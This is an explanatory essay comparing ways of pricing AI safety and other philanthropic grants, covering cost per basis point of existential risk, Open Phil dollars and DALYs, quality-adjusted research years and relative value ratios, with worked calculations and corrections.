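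The value of a basis point is a more useful guide for a government, which has far more to spend than a foundation. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, so avoiding a basis point of risk is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion across the US population. A comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts the break-even point for a government cost-benefit test at $16.5 trillion per percentage point, which is $165 billion per basis point. A foundation willing to pay up to either amount per basis point would approve almost any grant.

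Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated the cost of a pilot project to scale up food production after a nuclear war and compared it with a separate bar. Her estimate was about $260 million per basis point, below the group's rough bar of $500 million. But her 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, so the cost could easily have been above the bar.

### Sempere's thresholds

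Sempere looked for low prices that a funder should nearly always pay and high prices that a funder should nearly always refuse. His post is from July 2026, but SoGive commissioned the work a few years earlier, so the inputs are older than the post.

The most demanding threshold is about $5.4 million per basis point. Sempere assumes that people trying to reduce existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion between them and that the risk is 7% to 30%. He would consider it a good outcome if they spent all of the money and brought the risk to zero. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, that would be $9 billion divided by 1,800 basis points, or $5 million per basis point. Sempere thinks funders should eagerly fund anything this cheap.

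This threshold rises with the money available. With $50 billion and the same 18% risk, it would be $28 million per basis point. The threshold is also an average over the whole risk, and removing the last basis points would surely cost more than removing the first.

At the other end, Sempere imagines the largest effort that humanity could plausibly organise against a threat such as misaligned AI. It employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays each of them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. A project that costs more per basis point could not solve the problem even with that effort's entire budget, so Sempere would reject it. He admits that the limit doesn't strictly apply to a small donor, who may value the future more than humanity as a whole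 does. Cotra's $20 billion is near the top of the range.

The threshold in between is the price of ordinary technical AI safety research, which a funder could buy more of instead. Sempere estimates it from the record of the whole field:

- The field has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It has 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in it for three to seven years on average.

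The result is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million. SoGive's editors doubted all four inputs. They suspected that the field was smaller, had reduced more risk and had shorter careers than the estimate assumed, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. They also suspected that people cost more than assumed, which would raise it.

The mean cost in this model is $94 billion per basis point, thousands of times the median, which is an extreme example of the problem with averaging dollars per unit. The mean effect is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. A project has to cost less than that per basis point to beat research grants in expected value, so one at $20 million is well above the threshold even though it looks better than the median research grant.

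Sempere counts only the good the field has done, though he acknowledges that it may have done net harm, for example by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. He also notes that people close to the field were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Few new prices are available. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the estimated good their donations do. For catastrophes, the site uses "cost per microprobability", which for an existential catastrophe is the same as cost per microdoom. In 2026, its figure for AI safety was $1.2 million per microprobability, or $120 million per basis point. This is close to Zhang's price from five years earlier but should not count as confirmation, because language models produced most of the site's estimates and relied heavily on existing effective altruist research. The site also does not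 distinguish average from marginal effects.

Another price has an arithmetic problem. Sempere reports that the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model buy a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, which he converts to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point, more than 80 times as high. One of the figures must be wrong. The error matters little here because Rethink Priorities meant the settings as an illustration, but it is easy to confuse percentages, fractions and basis points, and hard to spot the mistake when nobody has a strong sense of what the answer should be.

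### The value of one more career

A simple model of AI safety careers estimates the effect of one more worker directly in microdooms. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that an ideal workforce would be 100,000, and that a workforce of that size would reduce existential risk by 20 percentage points. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a large workforce adds about the same benefit. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. The following formula reproduces the result:

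risk averted by *n* people = *A* × ln(1 + *n*) / ln(1 + *N*)

The effect of one more person is roughly *A* / (*n* × ln *N*), where *A* is the achievable reduction and *N* is the ideal workforce. Here that is 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), or about 50 in a million. The exact formula gives 49.4 in a million. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter.

| Change to the model | Microdooms averted by one more career |
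|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Achievable reduction of 2 points | 5 |
| Ideal workforce of 10,000 | 62 |
| Ideal workforce of 10 million | 35 |
| 1,100 people already in the field | 16 |
| Equal benefit from each person up to 100,000 | 2 |

The size of the ideal workforce hardly affects the estimate, because only its logarithm enters the formula. The number of people already in the field matters much more, and it has grown. The assumption of logarithmic returns matters most. If returns were instead linear between the same endpoints, the value of a career would fall from 49 microdooms to 2.

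The logarithmic curve also has the odd implication that the 350 people already in the field, only 0.35% of the ideal workforce, have removed 10.2 of the 20 percentage points. The first person alone would have removed 1.2 points. Anyone who doubts that a few hundred people have already cut the risk of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points should also doubt the figure of 49.

A second version of the model starts from that 10-point reduction and assumes that a tenth of the people account for nine-tenths of it. The average is then 286 microdooms averted per person, which is above the 90th percentile, and the median is 31. A funder who pays the average rate for a typical hire therefore overpays by a factor of nine.

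Suppose a ten-year career costs $150,000 a year, or $1.5 million in total. If it averts 49 microdooms, the cost is about $3 million per basis point of risk reduction, which beats even Sempere's most demanding threshold. If it averts 2, the cost is $75 million per basis point, which is worse than his median for ordinary safety research but still inside Zhang's comfortable range. Whether the grant is a bargain therefore depends on whether we assume a curve or a straight line, and nobody has data on the shape.

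Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, aimed to use sceptical inputs. He assumed that each doubling of the field's total research effort removes 5% of the AI risk, and that an undergraduate would contribute 1.7 of the field's roughly 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years before advanced AI arrives. He also assumed that 70% of the work would have happened anyway. With his default risk of 0.75%, the undergraduate's whole career would avert a few hundredths of a microdoom.

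Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, and Hazem added a correction, endorsing the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. If the estimate is 25%, the same career averts about one microdoom.

Neither model allows for work that does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Hazem that the hard part is making the effect positive at all, since even useless research takes attention away from better work. Michael Dickens, another commenter, argued that much past safety research had backfired by making AI easier to sell. If they are right, a funder needs to estimate the chance that a grant raises the risk, and can't do so with a model that starts from the field's total benefit.

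### Which risk, and over how long

Hazem's correction raised the value of a career more than thirtyfold, with no change in the researcher's work, because he estimated relative reductions in risk. A 5% cut in a risk of 0.75% is 375 microdooms, and a 5% cut in a risk of 25% is 12,500. Two funders can agree on an absolute number of microdooms without agreeing on the level of risk, but if they think of research as removing a fraction of the risk, they have to agree on its level first.

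Reports don't always make clear whether a reduction in risk is absolute or relative. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%, but its author can't tell which kind of reduction this is. Over 30 years, the spending totals $3 billion. If the 1% is a full percentage point, the price is $30 million per basis point. If it is 1% of a 10% risk, the price is $300 million per basis point. On Zhang's figures, the first price is clearly acceptable, and the second is acceptable only when the grant is urgent.

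The period over which risk is measured causes a similar problem. SoGive distinguishes the risk in one century from the total risk over humanity's whole future. Suppose people face a one-in-six risk every century for 8,000 centuries. Their chance of surviving all of them is practically zero. To raise that chance to one basis point, they would have to cut the risk in every century by 1,656 basis points, to about 11.

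A grant that affects only this century has a simpler conversion:

cut in total risk = cut in this century's risk × chance of surviving everything afterwards

If ten more centuries follow, each with a one-in-six risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 16%, so a basis point of risk removed this century counts as only 0.16 of a basis point in total. A price of $100 million per basis point becomes about $620 million. If the danger is concentrated in the next few decades and then nearly disappears, the two measures are almost equal. So people who agree on what a grant does this century can still disagree about how many microdooms it averts if they have different views of how long the dangerous period will last. SoGive thought that most of the answers to Zhang referred to this century, but it couldn't be sure.

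The unit also leaves open which outcomes count as a catastrophe. Sempere treats catastrophe as extinction for simplicity, while Zhang counts any event that permanently leaves the future with less than half the value it could have had. Under Zhang's definition, a grant that lifts a future from 49% of its potential to 51% scores as much as one that prevents extinction, while a grant that lifts a future from 60% to 90% scores nothing because neither outcome is a catastrophe. The larger gain in Neyman's example, which came from better outcomes after survival, would mostly go uncounted if the improved futures were already above the 50% threshold. A funder who wants to support work that improves such futures has to value it separately and decide how many microdooms it is worth.

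## Lives, health and money as the unit

A funder that measures AI grants in basis points of risk reduction can't compare them with malaria nets until it decides what a basis point is worth in health. One way to decide is to count the people alive today whom a grant might save. The funder then doesn't have to estimate how many people will live in the future, or settle whether people who don't yet exist should count. Someone who has only funded global health can also use the result, because it counts a death from AI the same as a death from malaria.

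### How Coefficient Giving prices health

The Open Phil dollar takes someone who earns $50,000 a year as its reference point. For people with other incomes, Hickman gives the formula

value in Open Phil dollars = 50,000 × ln((income + gain) / income)

The logarithm makes the same percentage raise equally valuable to everyone. An extra $100 is worth about 100 Open Phil dollars to someone who earns $50,000 and more than 9,000 to someone who earns $500.

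To put health on the same scale, the foundation asks how much income people would give up for a longer life. In most studies, people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more year. The foundation values a year of life the same as doubling someone's income for three years. Doubling an income for one year is worth 50,000 × ln 2, or about 35,000, so three years come to roughly 100,000 Open Phil dollars per DALY.

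The studies differ so widely that the figure of 100,000 is partly a choice. It doesn't affect comparisons between AI deaths and malaria deaths, since both are multiplied by it, but it does affect any comparison between health and cash.

The tuberculosis trial shows how Open Philanthropy turns an estimate of patient numbers into a score. It expected about 5.5 million people to be in treatment for drug-susceptible tuberculosis when a final trial finished, eight years after the grant. Roughly 6% of such patients die. The staff guessed that atorvastatin, if it worked, would cut deaths by a tenth, or 0.6 percentage points, and that 60% of patients would take it. That would avert about 19,900 deaths a year, or 539,500 DALYs at 27 DALYs per death. Open Philanthropy valued this benefit at $54 billion, which gave the trial its score of about 3,000x.

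The staff later changed their minds about three of the inputs.

| Input | At the time | Later view | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 30% | Lowers it by a quarter |
| Speed-up | 1 year | 3 years | Triples it |
| Wait before patients benefit | 8 years | 18 years | Lowers it, because there will be fewer patients |

They concluded that the score would rise overall. If cases keep falling by 2% a year, the rate they assumed for the first eight years, the longer wait reduces the benefit by about a fifth, and the three changes together give about 5,700x.

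The value of speeding up research is harder to predict in AI safety than in health. Tuberculosis kills people every year, so a treatment that arrives a year early prevents a year's worth of deaths. A year's head start on a method for controlling dangerous AI might save nobody if the danger comes much later or has already come. Its value depends on the chance that people will have the method when they need it only because it arrived early.

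### A grant that works through policy

Another of Open Philanthropy's examples looks more like an AI policy grant. A nonprofit wanted about $350,000 to validate a handheld device that detects lead in paint. The money would do good only if regulators adopted the device and manufacturers then changed their paint.

The staff gave the device a 50% chance of becoming a reference method. They assumed that countries accounting for 20% of the lead burden in the poorer world would adopt it, that paint causes 5% of the burden, and that adoption would remove 32% of the exposure from paint. Multiplying these gives a 0.16% reduction in a burden worth about $2.3 trillion in Open Phil dollars a year. They credited a tenth of the benefit to the device's development and 80% of that to their own funding, and assumed an eight-year speed-up, which gave a result of about 6,500x.

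The score stayed above 2,000x when the staff moved any single input to the pessimistic end of its range. But if the chance of success, the adoption rate, the share of credit and the two estimates of how much leaded paint would disappear are all set to their pessimistic values at once, the score falls to about 650x. An AI policy grant has just as many uncertain steps, and the last one is harder to estimate. Researchers have measured what lead does to children, so the staff could put a value on each unit of lead in a baby's blood, but nobody has comparable data on how much an audit law lowers the chance of extinction.

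### Several bars in one foundation

The 2,000x bar covers only the foundation's Global Health and Wellbeing grants, and not all of them. The farm animal team belongs to that division but uses a different bar, with its own weights for animals. The team that funds fundraising charities asks for $2 raised per dollar spent. Neither Open Philanthropy's post nor Hickman's guide gives a comparable unit or bar for the foundation's AI grants.

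The foundation once had a single benchmark. In 2015 it wanted every grant to do more good than giving the money to some of the world's poorest people. Its example was the charity GiveDirectly, whose recipients had an average income of about $290 a year, compared with $34,000 for Americans. After overheads, the money that would double one American's income for a year could double the income of about 106 recipients. This became a "100x" bar. According to Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, the foundation later stopped applying the bar to every grant because it also wanted to help animals and future generations, but kept it for grants that help people in the near term.

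By the end of 2018, GiveWell, which researches global health charities, estimated that its best charities were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. That meant 500x to 1,500x on Open Philanthropy's scale, so the foundation began to think of its bar as higher, at about 1,000x. Its staff looked back at 33 large grants in science and US policy and found that all had scored at least 100x, but only eight had reached 1,000x.

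Even those scores were probably too high. Programme officers made the calculations themselves, usually for grants they already wanted to recommend, and many left out diminishing returns or the chance that the underlying research was wrong. AI grantmakers who score their own proposals have the same incentives and are less likely to discover their mistakes.

GiveWell still uses multiples. GiveWell (2026) gives the example of a bar at 10 times its benchmark, which assumes that people consume $2.15 a day at 2017 purchasing power. This 10x can't be compared directly with Coefficient Giving's 2,000x because the two scales have different units. By Coefficient Giving's formula, $1 for someone with $290 a year is worth about 172 Open Phil dollars, so 2,000x is roughly 12 times as good as giving cash to people at 2019 incomes, before overheads. The two bars may therefore be quite close. GiveWell also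 warns readers not to take its estimates literally, and publishes them partly so that it can compare grants.

### What a basis point costs per life

With 8 billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 expected deaths. Zhang's comfortable price of $100 million per basis point therefore works out to $125 per life, and Cotra's upper limit of $20 billion works out to $25,000 per life.

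Converting these lives to Open Phil dollars requires a number of DALYs per death. The table uses 27, the figure from the tuberculosis calculation, which makes each death averted worth 2.7 million Open Phil dollars.

| Price per basis point | Cost per life | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $25M | $31 | 86,400x |
| $100M | $125 | 21,600x |
| $300M | $375 | 7,200x |
| $1B | $1,250 | 2,160x |
| $20B | $25,000 | 108x |

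A grant reaches the 2,000x bar if it costs less than about $1.1 billion per basis point. This limit assumes that an average person alive today would lose 27 healthy years. If the loss were 40 years, the limit would be $1.6 billion. Zhang was weakly against paying $1 billion per basis point, but a grant at that price would just about pass as a global health grant. At Cotra's $20 billion, a grant would be only about as cost-effective as the old cash benchmark.

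If somebody can buy a basis point for $100 million, these figures imply that a funder who cares only about people alive today should still prefer a good AI safety grant to a good health grant. At that price, the safety grant is eleven times as cost-effective as the health bar requires. That margin would be comfortable in global health, but the 70% interval around Buhl's estimate for emergency food production spanned a factor of more than a thousand.

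The conversion also leaves out everyone who has not been born, so funders who give future people much weight will think $125 a life greatly understates the grant's value. And it counts only extinction, so an AI takeover that left most people alive but powerless would be almost no loss on this scale but a total loss on Stein-Perlman's.

Some omissions make the grant look too good. A few of the 8 billion will die of other causes before any catastrophe, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. AI might also save lives, for example by speeding up medical research. If a grant delays AI, a funder who counts only present lives should therefore subtract the people who would die during the wait, which could be a large number if the delay is long. Estimates in basis points of existential risk cannot include those deaths.

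### What a government might pay

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income every year could be appropriate if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, depending on how well the spending works. He gives no value to future generations, so his argument relies only on people's interest in staying alive.

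His condition for the best level of spending is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With values he considers low, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

The full model assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he varies the inputs across 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, though it is zero in a third of them.

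These shares appear too high by the paper's own numbers, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP. But Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, and this spending eliminates two-thirds of it. The cause is probably a mismatch of units, since each period in the model lasts ten years while the value of life is measured in single years of consumption.

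Correcting the unit mismatch changes the conclusion. In Jones's quick test, a score above 1 means that some spending is worthwhile. His baseline scores 3, but dividing by ten to correct the units gives 0.3, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, the corrected score would again be 3.

A foundation shouldn't read much into that zero either, because Jones assumes that safety is extremely expensive. In his baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 25 basis points of risk, at nearly $1.2 trillion each. That is more than 10,000 times Zhang's price of about $100 million. Jones had no measurement of effectiveness, so he tried a wide range of values. Removing a basis point is worth $340 billion to Americans, which is far more than Zhang's price but less than a third of Jones's.

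### Why the value of a life isn't its price

One reader of Jones's paper objected that GiveWell's recommended charities can save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of $10 million. The same money would therefore save far more people through health charities, and do so with much more certainty.

As with basis points, the $10 million is a value, reflecting what Americans would pay to reduce their own risk of death, while the $5,000 is the price of saving a life in a poor country. Coefficient Giving's 2,000x bar contains a similar gap between what a DALY is worth and what the foundation expects to pay for one.

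The objection therefore changes the price that an AI grant has to beat. Saving 800,000 lives at $5,000 each costs $4 billion, so a basis point has to cost less than that. This test is easier to pass than the $1.1 billion one because a charity that saves a child with 58 years to live for $5,000 scores only about 1,200x on those years. If only the 340 million Americans count, a basis point is 34,000 expected deaths and has to cost less than $170 million. Zhang's $100 million figure is below both the $4 billion and $170 million limits, but his $300 million figure is below only the $4 billion limit.

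The $10 million figure is still right for some decisions. Another reader defended Jones, arguing that he was writing for policymakers, who use such values in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A government responsible for protecting its own citizens can't save American lives for $5,000 each by distributing malaria nets abroad.

### A safety career in charity donations

A calculator published in 2026 expresses the value of an AI safety career as donations to GiveWell's charities. Its default 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe turned out to be a mistake. Its author, a first-year university student, was choosing between safety research and earning money to give away.

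With the default inputs, one career saves about 3,400 lives in expectation, including those of many future people. The calculator assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future people. It halves that because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds the people alive now to get about 90 billion. At $4,000 a life, the career is worth $13.6 million.

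The author then discounts the donations, since AI also affects what it means to save a child from malaria:

- There is a 28.5% chance that advanced AI arrives soon and goes well. It then ends most poverty within a few years, and a donation keeps only 10% of its value because the child would probably have survived anyway.
- There is a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, in which the child gains about two years of life.
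- Otherwise the donation keeps its full value.

On average, a donation keeps 74% of its value. To match the career, the student would have to donate about $18.4 million halfway through it, or $5.1 million a year for the 3.6 years before advanced AI arrives.

Counting only the 8 billion people alive now lowers this to about $450,000 a year. Using the forecasters' actual figure of 25% raises it to roughly $15 million a year for present people alone, or $170 million with future people included. Even in a familiar unit, the result depends on how likely the catastrophe is and which people are counted.

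After the correction, the author warned that other figures were probably wrong too, because a language model had helped find the sources, and advised people to use their own numbers instead. The author had already said that two of the most influential inputs had no empirical basis: how much each doubling of research reduces the risk, and how likely humanity is to die out from other causes.

A commenter noted that the comparison doesn't help people who already give to AI safety, since they need to know whether to do the work or pay someone else to do it. The author had chosen GiveWell as the comparison to reach friends who believed in global health and doubted the danger from AI. An answer in basis points would have assumed the danger those friends doubted.

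### One model for nets, hens and AI policy

In 2023, Rethink Priorities built a more ambitious cross-cause model, which estimates the DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000 spent on global health, animal welfare or existential risk. Users enter a range for each input. The model draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges and calculates a result for each.

The model also randomly selects whether a project succeeds, has no effect or backfires. With the default settings, a small AI misalignment project has a 96.4% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good, so the project has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of making things worse.

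By default, the model covers only the next thousand years. With a longer time horizon and inputs its makers found plausible, existential risk projects had by far the highest expected value. But these estimates were so unstable that the average of 150,000 draws could be positive on one run and negative on the next. The average stabilized only after billions of draws. Nearly all the value came from a few cases in which humanity survived for a very long time and spread quickly through space. The leading animal projects also scored much higher than the leading health projects, though with somewhat more uncertainty.

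The model draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warned that this could determine the result. For example, if projects tend to backfire in the same worlds where humanity would have expanded fastest, risk reduction could appear massively harmful. Converting everything to DALYs doesn't help a funder who can't tell whether the total is positive or negative.

Its successor determines how Rethink Priorities' new Cross-Cause Fund divides donations among other funds, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund, three animal welfare funds, and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model estimates each fund's effects in its own terms, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering. It sorts the effects by when they happen and by how much weight to give unlikely outcomes, then converts them into a common unit.

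At launch, the unit was one year of human life. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a year lived with disability now has the weight of 1. The model then combines the scores from several moral outlooks and allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because their best opportunities are now funded.

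AI affects the calculation for every fund. At launch, an outlook with a 10% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe lowered the scores of funds that don't work on AI risk by 10%. This was the same kind of correction as the student's discount on malaria donations, but much smaller because it left out the possibility that AI goes well and makes some donations redundant. The current version lets users enter a separate multiplier for such changes.

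The first round of grants, described in Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, totaled more than $700,000. Animal welfare receives a relatively large share. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes this to the huge number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a lower risk of catastrophe. The model doesn't allocate everything to AI safety, partly because some of the outlooks it includes penalize bets with a low chance of success. The team found that views on risk, on the moral weight of animals and on whether anyone can foresee long-term effects affected the allocation at least as much as cost-effectiveness did.

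One commenter, Nick Laing, worried about who was making so many choices of this kind. He counted several animal welfare advocates among the researchers and nobody with a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that Laing had the wrong list of people, and that the project's leader had started in global health. Davis asked critics to point to specific inputs that looked biased, which they can do because the team publishes them. Publishing the inputs is an advantage over Stein-Perlman's unpublished conversion rates, even for someone who rejects every default.

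The model is much less useful for choosing between AI safety grants. It scores Longview's Frontier AI Fund as a whole, so it gives the same score to a research team and an audit campaign that both apply to that fund. It excludes donations to candidates like Bores, because the law bars charities like Rethink Priorities from supporting them. It also doesn't yet cover funds that mainly aim to bring more people into a field, such as by paying for fellowships.

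## Research-years and direct comparisons between grants

A funder choosing only among AI safety grants may not need a unit that also covers malaria nets. It could measure a more immediate result of each grant, such as how much useful research the money produces, or skip the unit and estimate how many times better one grant is than another. Neither method requires the funder to put a value on the whole future.

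### Counting research-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and tries to draw more people into the field, commissioned cost-effectiveness models of its own outreach programmes. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, who is at peak productivity and stays in the profession. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

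Weights convert other kinds of work into this standard. The Center counts a professor's year as ten scientist-years, and an engineer's or a PhD student's as a tenth of a scientist-year. It rates research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can trigger later) as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. A scientist with ten times the average ability who spends a year on trojans would produce 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. The model's remaining adjustments reduce this to 84 QARYs.

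Over a whole career, the formula is

QARYs per person = type of researcher × ability × career total of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The time discount reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. The Center applies it because new subfields often grow exponentially, so a person who joins three researchers can influence the field's direction far more than one who joins 300. At that rate, a research-year today is worth about six research-years eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a PhD. But some people think the best safety work needs more advanced models than anyone has yet. Someone who values research 20% more for each year of delay would value a research-year today at 0.23 research-years eight years from now. Switching between these two rates changes the value of a programme for students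 relative to one for working researchers by a factor of about 26.

The estimates compare people's careers with the careers they would have had without the programme. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest at a machine-learning conference, the Center assumed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would have worked on relevant trojans research anyway. The other half would have worked on topics with a relevance of 0.1, which makes the average 5.05. The Center guessed that the contest moved 2% of their later research towards trojans, raising the average to 5.15. The contest's lasting benefit comes from this increase of 0.1 across many people and years.

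### Where a 75-fold gap comes from

The Center compared the contest with a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and with paying someone to do trojans research.

| Programme | Cost | Cost per participant | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | $15 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | $200 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | $300 | 26 | 390 |
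| Talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social scored about 75 times as high per dollar as the contest. The Center built its model in stages and published the scores at each stage, so readers can see where the gap comes from.

| QARYs per $1M after adding | Social | Workshop | Contest | Social ÷ contest |
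|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 | 19 |
| Type of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 | 112 |
| Relevance of their work | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 | 72 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 | 74 |

At the first stage every participant counts the same, so the 19-fold gap comes entirely from cost per participant. This is mostly due to the programmes themselves, since prize money is expensive, but it also depends on who counts as a participant. For the social, the Center roughly estimated how many people stayed for more than five minutes, while contestants had to do research to enter.

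The next factor of six comes from the weights. The contest drew many engineers and the social drew many professors, and the model counts one professor as equal to a hundred engineers. A funder who thinks engineers do much of the useful work in AI safety would calculate a smaller gap from the same attendance list.

The model is based on much less evidence about how the social affected participants' research. The Center asked people who knew the programmes how participants' work might have shifted, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It describes most of its assumptions as second-hand guesses made "following a short moment of thought". A reader who ran the code was surprised to find that, in the model, the social produced about half a QARY per attendee, at $15 per attendee. Half a QARY is worth 1,000 hours of an average scientist's research. The Center recommends that future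 evaluations compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

Relevance ratings can also change a score by more than the whole gap. The Center scored an imaginary contest with slightly less prize money and a different topic, AI systems' aversion to power, which it gave a relevance rating of 100 instead of 10. The score rose from 390 to 9,900. The Center says the choice between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's benefit more than a thousandfold.

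The 75-fold gap is therefore weak evidence that socials are more cost-effective than contests. There is much stronger evidence that reaching hundreds of researchers costs far less per head than employing one, but this doesn't show how much the contact achieves. A funder with $1 million also couldn't buy 29,000 QARYs this way, because the social only needed $5,200. The Center didn't conclude that it should stop running prizes and workshops.

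### A law measured in research-years

Evaluators can check parts of a QARY estimate within a few years by counting attendees and looking up what they worked on afterwards. This is one reason the Center preferred QARYs to basis points of existential risk, which would also require strong assumptions about how research affects that risk.

Because the unit stays close to the research, it covers nothing else. Of the three applicants for the invented funder's $1 million, the research team and the fellowship could both get a score in QARYs. The campaign for an audit law would get zero even if the law passed, because lobbyists and legislators don't produce research. The Center's modellers acknowledge this as the unit's most important limitation and suggest two remedies. A funder could model how research-years affect some later outcome, such as existential risk, and compare all grants by that outcome.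 Or it could set a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, which would at least keep its decisions consistent.

The first remedy requires the estimates that the unit was meant to avoid. The second requires someone to decide how many research-years a better law is worth. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports roughly similar judgments. Its respondents valued a 5% improvement in American AI policy about the same as 13 more technical AI academics, or $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. One reader, who admitted to being biased, found this extremely implausible because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of only $2 million to $5 million, which is the cost of policy work rather than its value.

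If each academic is worth 100 QARYs, a 5% improvement in American policy is worth 1,300 QARYs. At the workshop's rate of 3,300 QARYs per $1 million, a funder could get the same benefit by spending about $390,000 on workshops. Anyone who finds that absurd has to raise the value of policy, lower the value of an academic, or doubt the workshop's score.

### Ratios instead of a unit

The other approach starts from comparisons. In *Relative value functions* (2023), Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute proposed storing the ratio of each item's value to every other item's value. He thinks people often give up on valuing things because no available unit suits everything on their list. With ratios, they can begin with the comparisons they find easiest and add a standard unit later as one more item.

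The invented funder's first estimates gave 2 units to the research team, 10 to the fellowship and 4 to the campaign. As ratios, they look like this, with each cell showing the value of the row divided by the value of the column:

| | Research team | Fellowship | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fellowship | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Campaign | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The funder doesn't need to estimate all nine cells. For any three items, the ratios should satisfy

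A/C = A/B × B/C

If the fellowship is worth 5 research teams and a research team is worth half a campaign, the fellowship must be worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 campaigns. Two comparisons are therefore enough to fill in the table. For 15 items, 14 comparisons would be enough, even though the items form 105 pairs.

One of Gooen's readers pointed out that any single column of a table like this determines all the others, so the funder might as well pick one item and use it as the unit. Gooen agrees that this works when each value is a single number. But he thinks the table has an advantage when values are uncertain, because a list of ranges doesn't show how the uncertainties are related.

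In his example, $5 is worth slightly less than five times as much as $1, because whatever makes a dollar more or less useful applies to both amounts. But nobody knows how much health a dollar buys an average person, so someone might value $1 at anywhere from 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and $5 at 0.005 to 500 minutes. If a computer divides the second range by the first as if they were unrelated, $5 comes out as 0.0015 to 17,000 times as valuable as $1, with an apparent chance of about one in three that $1 is worth more.

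Gooen solves this by writing the estimates as a short program. It defines the value of $5 as the value of $1 multiplied by a number between 4.7 and 5. For each simulated case, the program picks a value for $1, uses it to calculate the value of $5, and divides the second by the first. The value of $1 cancels, so the ratio stays between 4.7 and 5. If the funder later compares $5 with a small risk of death, that result will have a wide range, but the range for $5 compared with $1 will stay narrow.

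The format also suits people who disagree about causes. Two people may differ on whether climate work matters more than work on nuclear risk and still agree on how the climate projects compare with each other. They may even agree on a ratio when one of them thinks both projects do harm, since dividing one negative number by another gives a positive one. This is dangerous in AI safety, where some people think much past research has backfired, because a ratio of 3 could mean that one grant does three times as much good as another or three times as much damage. Gooen suggests storing the two grants' values as a pair when their signs are in doubt.

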